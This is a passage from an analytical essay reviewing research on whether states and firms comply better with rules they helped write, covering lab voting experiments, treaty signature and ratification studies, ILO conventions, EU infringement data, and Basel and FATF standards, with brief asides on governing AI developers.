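Laboratory researchers can control who makes a rule as well as who must follow it. Most of these experiments use games in which each player earns more by free-riding, but the group earns most if everyone cooperates. In 2006, Tyran and Feld tested fines for players who gave too little to a common fund. A fine too small to make free-riding unprofitable did little when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose markedly when the players had voted for it. Tyran and Feld argued that a vote for the fine led players to expect others to contribute, and that people tend to obey when they expect others to.

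Groups that vote for a fine contain more people who wanted one, so they can cooperate more even if voting itself has no effect. Suppose that half of all players favour a fine, and that under it supporters cooperate 70 percent of the time and opponents 30 percent, whoever introduced it. If experimenters impose the fine on everyone, 50 percent will cooperate. If players are instead randomly placed in groups of four, and each group adopts the fine when at least three members vote for it, then on average 80 percent of the players in the adopting groups will be supporters and 62 percent will cooperate. Comparing the two results would suggest that voting raises cooperation by 12 points, although in this example it has no effect. Random assignment to groups doesn't prevent this error, because the players' votes still determine which groups have the fine.

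To remove this selection effect, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) added a second lottery in *Institutions and Behavior*. Players voted on whether to change their game's payoffs to encourage cooperation. A computer then randomly decided whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself, and the players learned which had happened. Because the researchers knew how everyone had voted, they could compare supporters whose group had chosen the new payoffs with supporters who had received them from the computer, and do the same for opponents. The change increased cooperation more when the group chose it by vote than when the computer imposed it.

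Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei proposed a simpler correction in *The Democracy Effect*, weighting each type of voter by its share of the whole population. In the invented example, supporters and opponents would each count for half, so cooperation under the voted fine would be 50 percent and the false gain would disappear.

Researchers disagree about why voting might help. It could signal that other players intend to cooperate, or it could please only those whose side won. Tontrup and Gaissmaier, in *Democracy Premium*, compared participants in China and Germany and concluded that taking part can be enough by itself. If so, their result bears more directly on the claim about drafting than Tyran and Feld's does, because a state can signal its intentions as well by signing publicly as by voting, without having helped to write anything.

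The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) ran a similar game with students and workers in China, and participants cooperated most when the rule came from outside. The researchers attributed this to authoritarian norms. Authoritarian government alone can't explain the result, since Vietnam is also a one-party state and firms there responded well to being asked. The difference may be that the Vietnamese ministry asked for views but made the decision itself, whereas the Chinese participants could choose the rule. People who value authority might welcome a government that listens and still not want to govern themselves, but neither experiment tested this.

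*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, a 2023 review, covers experiments in which players can still gain by free-riding after they adopt a rule. Many of the experiments found that chosen rules produced more cooperation than imposed ones, but others found no difference, and the reviewers concluded that the benefit is not an established regularity. The incentive to free-ride matters for AI because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may gain on its competitors.

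### From factories and students to states and AI developers

The nearest AI parallel to the Vietnamese experiment is a regulator that asks small companies to comment on a draft safety rule. Frontier developers are much larger and already have lawyers and lobbyists. In Vietnam, participation mainly benefited firms with 10 to 200 employees. It was associated with lower compliance among firms with more than 200, but that estimate rests on few firms, since fewer than one in five had 50 or more employees. Large firms in the placebo group also already complied far more than small ones. Taussig and Malesky, in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, likewise thought that consultation helped small firms most, since they tend to start with the lowest opinion of regulators.

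The consequences of disobedience differ as well. A fire in a small Vietnamese workshop can kill the owner, who often works there. Malesky and Taussig were unsure whether their results would extend to pollution or food safety, where outsiders bear more of the harm. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would also fall on outsiders, while delaying its release could cost the developer billions of dollars. Players in a laboratory give up small sums, so their willingness to cooperate after a vote is weak evidence of what a company would do with that much money at stake.

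The findings are even harder to apply to states. The experiment improved firms' opinions of an authority that was going to regulate them anyway, and governments have no such authority above them. A small firm's owner, unlike a diplomat, can order the changes that compliance requires. Participation was also weaker in Vietnam than it is at a summit, since the firms only answered questions about a text that others controlled. The Vietnamese results therefore apply better to governments that are merely consulted than to those that draft a treaty.

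Even a lottery among governments could detect only large effects. Suppose an international body randomly invited half of the 193 UN members to help draft a rule, and later checked which states complied. If about half of all states complied, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the two groups. In Vietnam, it took more than 800 firms to detect a 3.8-point gain in compliance over the placebo group.

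## Do states that negotiate a treaty go on to sign, ratify and obey it?

No one has randomly assigned states to help draft treaties, so researchers rely on the records of real treaties. These show when each state signed or ratified, but seldom who wrote the text. Researchers therefore use substitutes for authorship, such as the number of diplomats a state sent or the legal route by which it joined, so their findings depend heavily on how well those substitutes measure authorship.

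### More delegates, more signatures

In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, on subjects as different as chemical weapons, tobacco and sugar. All were open to every state and had separate steps for signature and ratification. The study records when each of 193 states signed and ratified each treaty, up to 2008.

The study measured participation for all 52 treaties by the size of each state's permanent mission to the United Nations in New York. For 13 prominent treaties, it also used participant lists to count the delegates each state sent to the first session, or to the next one if the first list was missing.

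To relate these counts to the dates, they used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It starts from the states that have not yet signed a treaty and estimates the rate at which they sign in each following year. A state that signs in the first year therefore counts differently from one that signs in the ninth, and a state that never signs still adds information for every year it holds out. In the version they chose, the Cox model, each characteristic of a state multiplies an underlying rate:

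signing rate in year t = underlying rate in year t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ might be the number of delegates and x₂ the level of democracy. The researchers estimate the weights b₁ and b₂ from the data. The term exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The underlying rate can rise or fall in any pattern as the treaty ages.

Sending one more delegate to the talks was associated with a 1.5 to 5.3 percent higher signing rate. These increases are relative, not percentage points. If 10 of every 100 states that had not yet signed would otherwise sign in a given year, one more delegate from each would correspond to 10.2 to 10.5 signing.

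The estimates depend on which other factors the model includes. In the table, country traits are democracy, wealth, legal tradition and whether the state formed after 1989. An asterisk marks an estimate too small to distinguish from chance.

| Change in rate for one more diplomat | Controls for region and subject | Controls for country traits | Both sets of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, delegates at the talks (13 treaties) | +5.3% | +2.4% | +1.5% |
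| Ratifying, delegates at the talks (13 treaties) | +2.2% | −0.3%* | +0.3%* |
| Signing, staff at the UN mission (52 treaties) | +1.9% | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Ratifying, staff at the UN mission (52 treaties) | +0.5% | 0.0%* | −0.1%* |

States with larger delegations are more likely to sign in every version of the model, though the link shrinks by more than two thirds between the first column and the last. For ratification, the link disappears once the model includes country traits. With both sets of controls, the estimates for the 13 treaties are 1.5 percent for signing and 0.3 percent for ratifying, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could account for the difference. The contrast is clearer across all 52 treaties, where the measure of participation is worse.

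For most states the effect on signing is also small. A state near the top of the ordinary range of delegation sizes was between 1.05 and 1.17 times as likely to sign as one near the bottom. Because the effects multiply, a state with 52 delegates would be between 2 and 15 times as likely to sign as a state with none, but only Germany ever sent 52, and its average was 11.

### Why signing and ratifying come apart

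Elsig and Milewicz attribute the pattern to who makes each decision. Diplomats, who know the text better than their ministers do, advise governments on whether to sign. Once a treaty goes to parliament, opposition parties and interest groups matter more, and diplomats usually stay out of the debate. Some think joining in would be counterproductive.

In their account, negotiating gives a diplomat two reasons to recommend signing. First, she has a stake in the text, because her own wording in the treaty is evidence that she did her job well. Second, she has a stake in her relationships with the other negotiators, who have traded concessions and expect each other to honour the whole deal. Both motives resemble the embarrassment that Hudec saw among GATT's founders, but their effect ends sooner because the diplomat's influence fades once her government has signed.

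Their illustrations come from memoirs of the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. The deputy head of Brazil's delegation was happy with one article because it repeated, almost word for word, instructions from his capital that the delegation had hesitated to propose. A Canadian delegate recalled that personal relationships helped overcome differences. These memories make the mechanism plausible, although people who write memoirs of a negotiation may be unusually proud of it. The Brazilian example also fits a simpler explanation, that Brazil got the article it wanted and might have signed gladly whoever had written it.

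Elsig and Milewicz also point to the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131, as diplomats in New York urged their capitals to sign. Many of those states were slow to ratify. The surge provides little evidence about the effect of drafting, because the text and its drafters were the same before and after the attacks.

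The rankings of states show a similar pattern. Japan and the United States sent the largest delegations, on average, to the 13 negotiations, but neither is among the leading signatories or ratifiers of the 52 treaties. Germany, Italy, France and Britain also sent large delegations and are among the leading signatories, but not the leading ratifiers. The leading ratifiers are mostly Eastern European countries such as Romania, Slovenia and Latvia, which sent few people. Several of them were then preparing to join the European Union, which gave them a reason to ratify that was unrelated to any role in drafting.

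Domestic approval can be hard to obtain in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short. The United States has not ratified the Law of the Sea Convention either, although *The United States and Multilateral Treaties* (its introduction) counts every president from Ronald Reagan to Barack Obama as a supporter. Reagan's administration had, however, refused to sign it because of its rules on seabed mining.

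### What a head count leaves out

Elsig and Milewicz treat a delegation's size as a measure of influence because large teams can cover several drafting groups at once. This is reasonable, since one delegate cannot follow three parallel sessions, but size measures only attendance. It doesn't show who wrote the text, and a count made at the first session comes before most of the drafting.

The size of a state's mission in New York is an even weaker measure. It is the same for a treaty on sugar as for one on nuclear terrorism, and its correlation with national power is 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The size of delegations to particular talks has a correlation of only 0.21 with power, so Elsig and Milewicz conclude that it doesn't simply reflect the interests of powerful states.

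A government's interest in a particular treaty is separate from its power, however. Germany sent nobody to some of the 13 negotiations and 52 people to another, and the American delegation ranged from 0 to 27. Governments presumably send more people to talks they care about, and they may be more willing to sign the results for the same reason. Elsig and Milewicz note that host countries and their neighbours also tend to send more people. None of their controls measures how much a government wanted a given treaty before the talks began, so this prior interest could explain some or all of the link with signing.

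Elsig and Milewicz chose prominent treaties partly because these seemed a harder test, since political leaders watch their diplomats more closely when a treaty matters at home. But prominence also gives interested governments a stronger reason to send a large team. Four of the 13 treaties are the UN convention against organised crime and its three protocols, which governments probably treated as one decision, leaving fewer than 13 independent cases. They did find that allowing for similarities within each treaty left their main results unchanged.

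A better study would compare each delegation's proposals with the final text, as they suggest. It could then test whether a state signs sooner when its wording is kept than when it is dropped. It could also compare the same state across treaties, which would remove any constant difference between, say, Norway and Japan.

Opening the process to people outside government may matter more for ratification than the number of diplomats. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, examined the ratification decisions of 154 countries on 178 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2011. Countries were more likely to ratify treaties that admit non-state actors, such as campaign groups and business associations, to the regular meetings of the parties. These groups can supply expertise, explain the treaty to voters at home and make it seem more legitimate.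 But the meetings take place after governments have written the treaty, so the finding concerns access to later decisions rather than participation in drafting. Governments that are willing to admit such groups may also tend to write treaties they are ready to ratify.

### Do negotiators treat their citizens better afterwards?

*Committed to Rights* (Comstock, 2021) uses measures of how governments treat their citizens to examine what states do after joining human rights treaties. It distinguishes four legal routes into a treaty, namely signature, ratification, accession and succession, in which a new state takes over the commitments of an old one. States that stayed out of the negotiations and later acceded had worse human rights practices than those that had negotiated. Comstock reasons that negotiating states take seriously the terms they agreed with one another and want to defend a treaty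 they shaped.

Comstock identified negotiators by how they joined a treaty, counting states that ratified as negotiators and states that acceded as non-negotiators. But all nine core UN human rights treaties let states sign, ratify or accede whether or not they took part in the drafting. France, India and Greece helped to negotiate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and fair trial, and then acceded to it. Andorra, the Bahamas and Botswana signed and ratified it without having negotiated it. Pakistan signed only in 2008, more than forty years after the Covenant's adoption, so any influence of the drafting on its officials would have had to last that long.

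If errors of this kind are random, they would make Comstock's finding an underestimate. Suppose that 60 percent of negotiating states comply and 40 percent of the others do, and that the two groups are equal in number. If a researcher puts a random quarter of each group in the wrong category, the gap will appear to be 10 points instead of 20. The more serious possibility is that the choice between ratification and accession reflects something else about a state, such as how early it wanted to join or how its constitution handles treaties, that also affects how it treats its citizens.

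The figures for the Covenant give some reason to suspect this. Among states that had joined the UN before 1964, and so could have taken part in most of the drafting, ratification had a statistically significant link with better practices. Among states that joined later, accession had such a link. On average, early members that ratified also protected rights less well than early members that acceded or late members that ratified. If having negotiated were the main cause of better practices, the early ratifiers should have protected rights better than both of those groups.

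States negotiated the Covenant for different reasons, and some wanted to weaken it. Simmons's *Why Commit?* recounts Andrew Moravcsik's observation that the United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran against compulsory enforcement. Drafting is unlikely to have had the same effect on a democracy that resisted outside scrutiny as on a dictatorship that feared it, yet both count as negotiating states.

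One way to deal with selection is to find an instrument, a factor that influences whether or how a state commits itself but has no other influence on its later conduct, so that it works a little like a lottery. Such factors are rare. Legal tradition seems to influence commitment but may not qualify. Simmons found that governments in common-law countries, where judges make much of the law, are reluctant to put rights commitments into treaties, and Elsig and Milewicz estimated that these countries sign treaties of all kinds at only about 70 percent of the rate of others. But their courts may also protect citizens in a different way, in which case legal tradition would affect their human rights record even if they never joined a treaty.

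Comstock also found that, in countries where parliament must approve ratification, rights practices improved after signature rather than after ratification. Together with the evidence on delegations, this suggests that diplomats who take part in drafting might persuade their government to sign. Campaigners and reform-minded leaders could then use the signature to press for reform at home. However, no study has followed the same states through all these steps. Leaders who sign may also have begun reforms already, like the countries that lifted payment restrictions before accepting the IMF's Article VIII. For the Covenant, the estimated effect of ratification in countries that require parliamentary approval was negative, so part of the gain after signature may not have lasted.

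### Labour conventions, where every member has a seat

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that has written labour standards since 1919, offers a different test because it is designed to involve all its members in drafting. Each country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes individually. *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations* (Boockmann, 2000) describes the process. Staff first survey national law and send every government a questionnaire about obstacles to applying the proposed standard. A committee then discusses a draft, usually in two successive years, and any member can propose amendments. These committees averaged 148 members between 1974 and 1997. Finally, the conference votes, and a convention passes with a two-thirds majority.

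The votes are rarely close. About 90 percent of votes were in favour from the 1960s to the 1980s, and about 80 percent in the 1990s. Most of the opposition came from employers, and very few government delegates voted no. No convention failed at the final vote between 1960 and 1997.

Few member states ratify a convention within a decade of its adoption. Among states that were members when the conference adopted a convention, Boockmann estimated that 16.6 percent had ratified it after 10 years and 25.3 percent after 25 years. For conventions adopted between 1975 and 1995, Boockmann (2001) put the ten-year figure at about 13 percent. Even if every government that ratified had voted yes, and governments voted yes as often as other delegates, only about one in seven of the governments that voted yes would have ratified within a decade.

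This comparison uses totals, so it doesn't show which governments voted for a convention and then failed to ratify it. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that helping to draft a convention leads governments to ratify it. The ILO allows no reservations, so governments cannot exclude the parts they dislike, and a yes vote does not bind them. They must still submit each convention to their parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but according to a 1977 ILO report fewer than half fully met even that duty. In 1997 the ILO's director-general proposed making governments more accountable for conventions they had voted for.

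A government's yes vote may reflect concern for its reputation in Geneva more than its plans to accept the rule at home. *Mixed Motives* (Boockmann, 2002) examined how government delegates avoided voting yes between 1977 and 1995. Abstaining and not voting had the same effect on the result, so a delegate who cared only about the result would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. Delegates did distinguish between them, which suggests that they also cared about how their votes looked.

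Ratification depends on domestic conditions, much as Elsig and Milewicz would expect. According to Boockmann, ratification in industrialised countries depended on the government's preferences and the strength of left-wing parties in parliament. In developing countries, the cost of meeting the standard mattered. The subject of the convention also mattered. After 25 years, states had ratified 49.4 percent of the human rights conventions open to them, compared with 23.6 percent of the others.

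The number of ratifications now varies even more between conventions. Nordic Labour Journal's *Sweden's century-long relationship with the ILO* reported that in August 2020 the convention on the worst forms of child labour became the first that all 187 members had ratified. According to the same article, France had ratified 127 conventions, Britain 88 and the United States 14. All three countries had the same number of votes in the conference. Formal participation therefore cannot explain why France ratified nine times as many conventions as the United States, though French officials may have done more of the drafting.

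Ratifying a labour convention doesn't prove compliance either. Conventions on the minimum working age had no effect on child labour up to the early 1990s, according to a preliminary result from Boockmann's research project reported in ZEW's *The International Labour Organisation (ILO) as an international negotiation system*. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* covers 1981 to 2011 and links ratification of seven core conventions with less respect for workers' rights. Ratification may not be the cause, since governments criticised for their treatment of workers may ratify to quieten the criticism.

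### States that shaped a text and stayed out

Some states have worked hard on a treaty and then declined to join it. Governments drafted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in a UN working group between 1979 and 1989. American delegates were among the most active, and pressed for articles on freedom of expression, association and privacy that resembled rights in their own constitution. The United States signed in 1995, but no president has sent the convention to the Senate. When Somalia ratified it in 2015, the United States became the only UN member that had not.

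Much of the Convention on the Rights of the Child suited American law. One exception was its ban on executing people for crimes they committed as children, because some American states still allowed such executions. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, but the United States still did not ratify the treaty. Opponents at home objected to an international body reviewing how Americans raise their children, and American amendments in the working group were unlikely to resolve that objection.

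American negotiators influenced much of the detail on crimes and procedure in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, but they lost on the main issue. They wanted to keep American citizens beyond the court's reach unless the United States consented, and the other governments did not accept this. The conference adopted the text in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. President Clinton's administration still signed on 31 December 2000, the last possible day, to have a say in the court's development, as Elsig and Milewicz note. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that it did not intend to ratify.

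Comstock judged that the United States had since cooperated with the court on the whole, for example by not vetoing the UN Security Council's request for an investigation in Darfur. But it also imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025. Its behaviour has varied with the president and with whom the court was investigating, even though its part in the drafting has stayed the same.

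India helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but never signed it. India had asked the UN General Assembly to take up the subject in 1964, and it sat on the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that negotiated the text. Its delegates argued that countries with nuclear weapons should accept duties as well as countries without them. The final treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India objected to this bargain, abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An outvoted government in the European Union is still bound by the result, but India could stay outside the treaty.

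These cases disprove the claim that states always join treaties they helped to write. They also count against the idea that a fair hearing leads the losing states to accept the result, at least when national security is at stake. India had a seat and a long hearing, and the United States had more influence in Rome than almost any other state. The children's convention is a harder case for the idea that drafters join because the text suits them, since they got much of what they wanted and domestic politics still kept them from joining.

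Cases of states that helped draft a treaty and then stayed out don't show how often drafters join compared with other states. Scholars remember these cases because they are surprising, and write less about drafters that ratify quickly. Suppose 40 of 50 drafting states join a treaty, along with 90 of the 140 other states. The ten drafters that stayed out would give scholars plenty to write about, even though drafters joined at a higher rate than other states (80 percent against 64 percent).

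They also do not show what a state would have done if it had not taken part. If India had stayed out of the Geneva talks, it might have refused the treaty sooner, or signed it with less thought. Historians can search the archives for signs that the talks changed minds in Delhi, but the treaty gave India a particular reason to refuse that would have existed whether or not its diplomats took part.

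## Do states comply less with rules they had no part in writing?

Most European Union laws bind every member once a large enough majority passes them, even members that voted against. Since 2014 that majority has generally been 55 percent of governments, representing 65 percent of the Union's population. Each government therefore has to carry out laws from negotiations it won and from negotiations it lost. Comparing its compliance with the two kinds of law rules out explanations based on constant differences between countries, such as wealth.

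A directive is an EU law that sets a result and a deadline but lets each member state choose the national rules to achieve it. Writing a directive into national law is called transposition. If the European Commission, the EU's executive body, believes a member state has broken EU law, it can bring a legal action called an infringement proceeding, which can end with a fine from the Court of Justice.

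Early in a proceeding, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice. If that fails, it sends a reasoned opinion, which researchers often use to count violations. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) uses a database of more than 13,300 violations recorded between 1978 and March 2019. The data come from the Commission's internal records, which it offered after Börzel noticed that its published totals didn't match its own lists of cases. In return, Börzel had to drop the hand-counted figures. The records cover both faulty transposition and faulty application, but the Commission depends heavily on complaints from citizens and firms to learn that a country is ignoring a law it has properly transposed.

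### Opposition through the back door

A government that opposes a directive but loses in the Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws, might resist later by writing it into national law late or incorrectly. Political scientists call this "opposition through the back door". If this is common, states comply less with rules that others wrote over their objections.

One group of researchers traced 26 infringement procedures over six labour-law directives in the 15 states that then made up the European Union. Back-door opposition occurred only occasionally. Some governments resisted implementing a directive that they hadn't opposed during drafting. Often opposition played no part. Ministries were slow, officials misread the text, or a government tied the directive to another reform that then stalled. Because the researchers started from cases that had already gone wrong, they could explain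 the failures but not show whether opponents failed more often than supporters.

Statistical studies comparing the two groups disagree. According to Börzel, some found that voting no or abstaining in the Council went with more violations, some found that it went with fewer, and some found no significant difference. Thomson (2010), in *Opposition through the back door in the transposition of EU directives*, also described the existing answers as mixed. Thomson noted that most earlier work used aggregate measures and left out the Commission, whose vigilance affects whether resistance is worth trying. Thomson instead examined specific provisions within directives.

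A study that measures compliance with whole directives could easily miss the effect of a government's objections to particular provisions. In an invented example, a government objects to two of a directive's 20 provisions. It breaks those two 30 percent of the time and the other 18 only 10 percent of the time. Its average rate for the whole directive is 12 percent, against 10 percent for a government that objected to nothing, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to two.

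Directives usually set minimum standards, so a government that lost because it wanted a stricter rule can comply and then go further at home. A study that groups it with governments that wanted a weaker rule will underestimate how much those governments resist. Votes also record disagreement poorly, because ministers often look for consensus even when a majority would be enough. A government that objected strongly may vote yes after winning a concession.

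The concession may be vague wording. In *The paradox of compliance*, Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007) considered both a state's incentive to deviate from a directive and the discretion the directive allowed. When a directive allows wide discretion, a reluctant state may be able to carry on much as before without breaking the law. Its compliance would then be weak evidence that the directive had changed anything.

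The best-known recent refusal to comply was over refugees. In September 2015 the Council voted to move asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other members. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, and Hungary took nobody. But Romania accepted several hundred people despite its vote. Poland voted in favour, but the new government it elected the following month took nobody, the same result as in Hungary. The Court ruled in 2020 that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law, more than two years after the scheme had ended.

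### States with the most influence

Governments also try to "upload" their own rules to the European level, in Börzel's term, so that they have little to change at home. If uploading were the main cause of compliance, the states with the most influence over EU law should comply best.

Börzel tested a related argument on the 15 older members between 1979 and 2012, using the number of reasoned opinions each received in a year. The study measured voting power by how often a state's vote could turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Each extra point of voting power was associated with about 7 percent more reasoned opinions, and each extra point on a scale of bureaucratic quality with about 4 percent fewer. Both results were statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

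So the states best placed to shape the law broke it more often. Börzel attributes this to their greater power to resist enforcement. Portugal and Denmark tend to give in early, whereas Italy, France and Germany often let a case go to the Court, and some powerful states have defied even a second judgment. The finding doesn't show that influence over a text makes a state less willing to follow it, because voting power measures a government's chance to shape the law, not how the government used that chance. Large countries also have more people and firms who might complain to the Commission, which could raise their number of recorded violations.

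A stranger result gives uploading some indirect support. Each extra point of public opposition to EU membership went with about 2 percent fewer reasoned opinions, and ten extra points with about 18 percent fewer. Börzel argues that a Danish minister can plausibly tell the Council that voters at home won't accept a burdensome rule, and so obtain a less burdensome one. Britain, also a good complier, could do the same or obtain an exemption. But the test measured only opposition and violations, not concessions. If Börzel is right, bargaining helped these states comply by reducing what they had to do. That would not show that taking part made them more willing to accept a burden.

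Three of the EU's founding members are another problem for the claim that states comply better with rules they helped write. Italy, France and Belgium have helped write European law since the 1950s, and all three are among the members with the worst compliance records.

### The states that joined from 2004

Ten countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the European Union in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. They had to adopt thousands of existing laws. Sedelmeier (2016) points out in *Compliance after Conditionality* that they had no part in making those laws and so could not make them easier to adjust to. They were also poorer than the older members and generally had weaker administrations. Once they had joined, the Union could no longer threaten to refuse them membership. Almost any theory of compliance would have predicted that they would comply poorly.

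The expected drop in compliance didn't come, at least in the Commission's records. *After conditionality*, an earlier paper by Sedelmeier, found that virtually all the new members outperformed virtually all the old ones in the first four years after accession. The 2016 paper, which covered 2005 to 2010 and counted both reasoned opinions and referrals to the Court, found the same pattern. Poland and the Czech Republic did worst among the ten newcomers, but still better than the average older member.

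Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to every round of enlargement. They expressed the number of reasoned opinions against each new member as a share of the median for older members in the same year. This adjusted for growth in EU law and changes in the Commission's habits, which affect old and new members alike. They followed each group of new members for ten years from its second year of membership.

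| Joined | States | General administrative capacity | Preparation before joining | Violations compared with older members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | Mostly high | No comparable process | Fewer |
| 1981 and 1986 | Greece, Spain, Portugal | Weak | No comparable process | More; over double by the sixth year |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | High | Already applied single-market law | Fewer |
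| 2004 and 2007 | Twelve, mostly formerly communist | Mostly weak | Years of conditions and monitoring | Fewer |

Three of the four groups of latecomers thus complied better with the law than the states that had written it. The southern countries were the exception. They and the eastern countries started from similarly unfavourable positions, so something else must explain why their records diverged.

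### Why the newcomers did well

Börzel and Sedelmeier considered whether the good results might be temporary, since the Commission may be lenient with new members and new members may try especially hard at first. They found signs of this in the southern group and perhaps in the 1995 group, but otherwise early records predicted later ones well. Temporary exemptions couldn't explain much either. The eastern members received fewer of them, relative to the body of law, than the 1973 and 1995 groups had, and many of the special arrangements were restrictions that older members had imposed on the eastern members, such as limits on access to labour markets.

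They favored the entry process as the explanation. Before 2004, candidates had to adopt EU law and undergo repeated assessments before they could join. Sedelmeier identifies two effects of this process that could have lasted after the reward of membership was granted. The first is administrative: to transpose so much law so quickly, candidates set up central units that tracked each commitment and checked its quality, and some used fast-track procedures that bypassed parliament. These units could be excellent even where the rest of the civil service was weak. Governments later scaled back some of them, but others survived.

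The other effect was on how governments saw themselves. The Commission's annual reports made candidates compete with one another, and Sedelmeier argues that they learned to treat compliance as the mark of a good member. The older members had never gone through this. If the argument is right, pro-European governments should comply better than other governments in the new members, but not necessarily in the old ones. Sedelmeier looked for combinations of conditions that went with good compliance records in each group, and the results supported both effects. But the analysis covered only ten new members and 15 old ones, and it measured specialised EU capacity at only one point in time.

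The candidates' experience fits poorly with the idea that states obey when they think the process was fair. Candidates resented the top-down process, which many people criticised, yet they complied well afterwards. Drafting normally combines preparation with a say in the text, but the candidates learned in detail what the rules required, and built the offices to apply them, without having any say. The managerial school's view that preparation matters fits this history better than the view that authorship itself does.

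The statistical evidence that the entry process affected compliance is fragile. Börzel and Sedelmeier tested it on each new member's first ten years, using three measures of violations. With the first measure, entry conditions had no significant effect. With the second, they had a significant effect when the model controlled for national wealth, but not when it controlled for bureaucratic quality instead. The effect was significant with either control only for the third measure, the absolute number of violations. Only the countries in the eastern round faced entry conditions, so the tests can't separate the effect of those conditions from that of anything else peculiar to those countries.

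Selection is also part of the explanation. Entry conditions may have changed the candidates, but they also let the Union screen out any that weren't ready, much as the IMF did with Article VIII. Bulgaria and Romania, for example, had to wait until 2007.

The new members also gained votes as soon as they joined, so their record mixes laws written without them and directives they helped to adopt. A better test would compare the two within each state to see whether it did worse on the older laws. The totals can show that exclusion from the original drafting didn't produce a generally bad record, but they can't rule out an effect.

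### Good law on paper

Critics suspect that the eastern members adopt EU law on paper and then neglect it. Ademmer (2018), in *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, sums up the research as showing that these states do well on formal transposition but struggle with implementation. Studies of social policy directives described a "world of dead letters", in which correct national laws had little effect in workplaces. If local unions and campaign groups are weak, the Commission will also receive fewer complaints, so its records will make a country look more compliant than it is.

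The evidence that eastern members generally apply EU rules less well is weaker than this suggests. Social policy, especially equality at work, is hard to enforce in the older members too. Börzel and Sedelmeier cite a study of 24 directives in four policy areas, which examined practical application as well as legal texts. It found the gap between law and practice no wider in the new members than in the old, except in social policy. Another study found no failure particular to the eastern members in electronic communications, consumer protection or animal welfare. But as Börzel notes, some of this work relies on reports by consultancies that the Commission often hired, and the studies cover few policy areas.

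### Banking and money-laundering rules

Outside the EU, the closest parallels are two sets of financial standards that a small group wrote and much of the world later adopted. Neither is a treaty, so states can refuse them without breaching a legal obligation.

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central banks of a group of rich economies had set up in 1974, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Supervisors from only about a dozen countries wrote the accord, but almost every country with internationally active banks introduced it. Adopting it reassured foreign investors and regulators, though a country can gain that reassurance without enforcing the rules strictly. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, several governments in the region adopted stricter banking rules, some as conditions of emergency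 loans, and then let supervisors apply them loosely. The political scientist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance". A bank can report a healthy capital ratio, for example, if its supervisor lets it describe bad loans as good ones.

The Committee's own members have also departed from its standards. In 2014 its assessors graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", although nine EU countries had seats on the Committee. In 2017 the members agreed the final part of Basel III, the next set of rules, and they later set January 2023 as its starting date. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks. Britain delayed its start to 2027, and the United States still had no final rule at the end of 2025.

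Breaking money-laundering standards carries a harsher penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations. Starting in 2000, it examined 47 non-members and listed 23 as uncooperative. Foreign banks make extra checks on customers in listed places, which makes payments slower and more expensive. By October 2006, all 23 had made enough changes to leave the list.

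Much of the FATF's success was in getting countries to pass laws. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations in place, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still struggled to investigate and prosecute cases and confiscate assets. Its evaluators now grade a country's laws separately from their results, because a government can pass a model law in a few months without training any investigators.

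An experiment with private firms shows that states that didn't help write a rule don't always comply with it less in practice. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, in over 180 countries. FATF rules require such firms to identify the real owner. Many tax havens had been threatened with blacklisting, and firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than those in rich countries. American firms were among the most lax, although the United States had helped to found the FATF.

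The FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency of company ownership in 2016. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the grade rose in 2024. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. Membership doesn't always keep a country off the FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF added South Africa, a member since 2003, in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after it had worked through 22 required reforms.

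### When pressure can replace authorship

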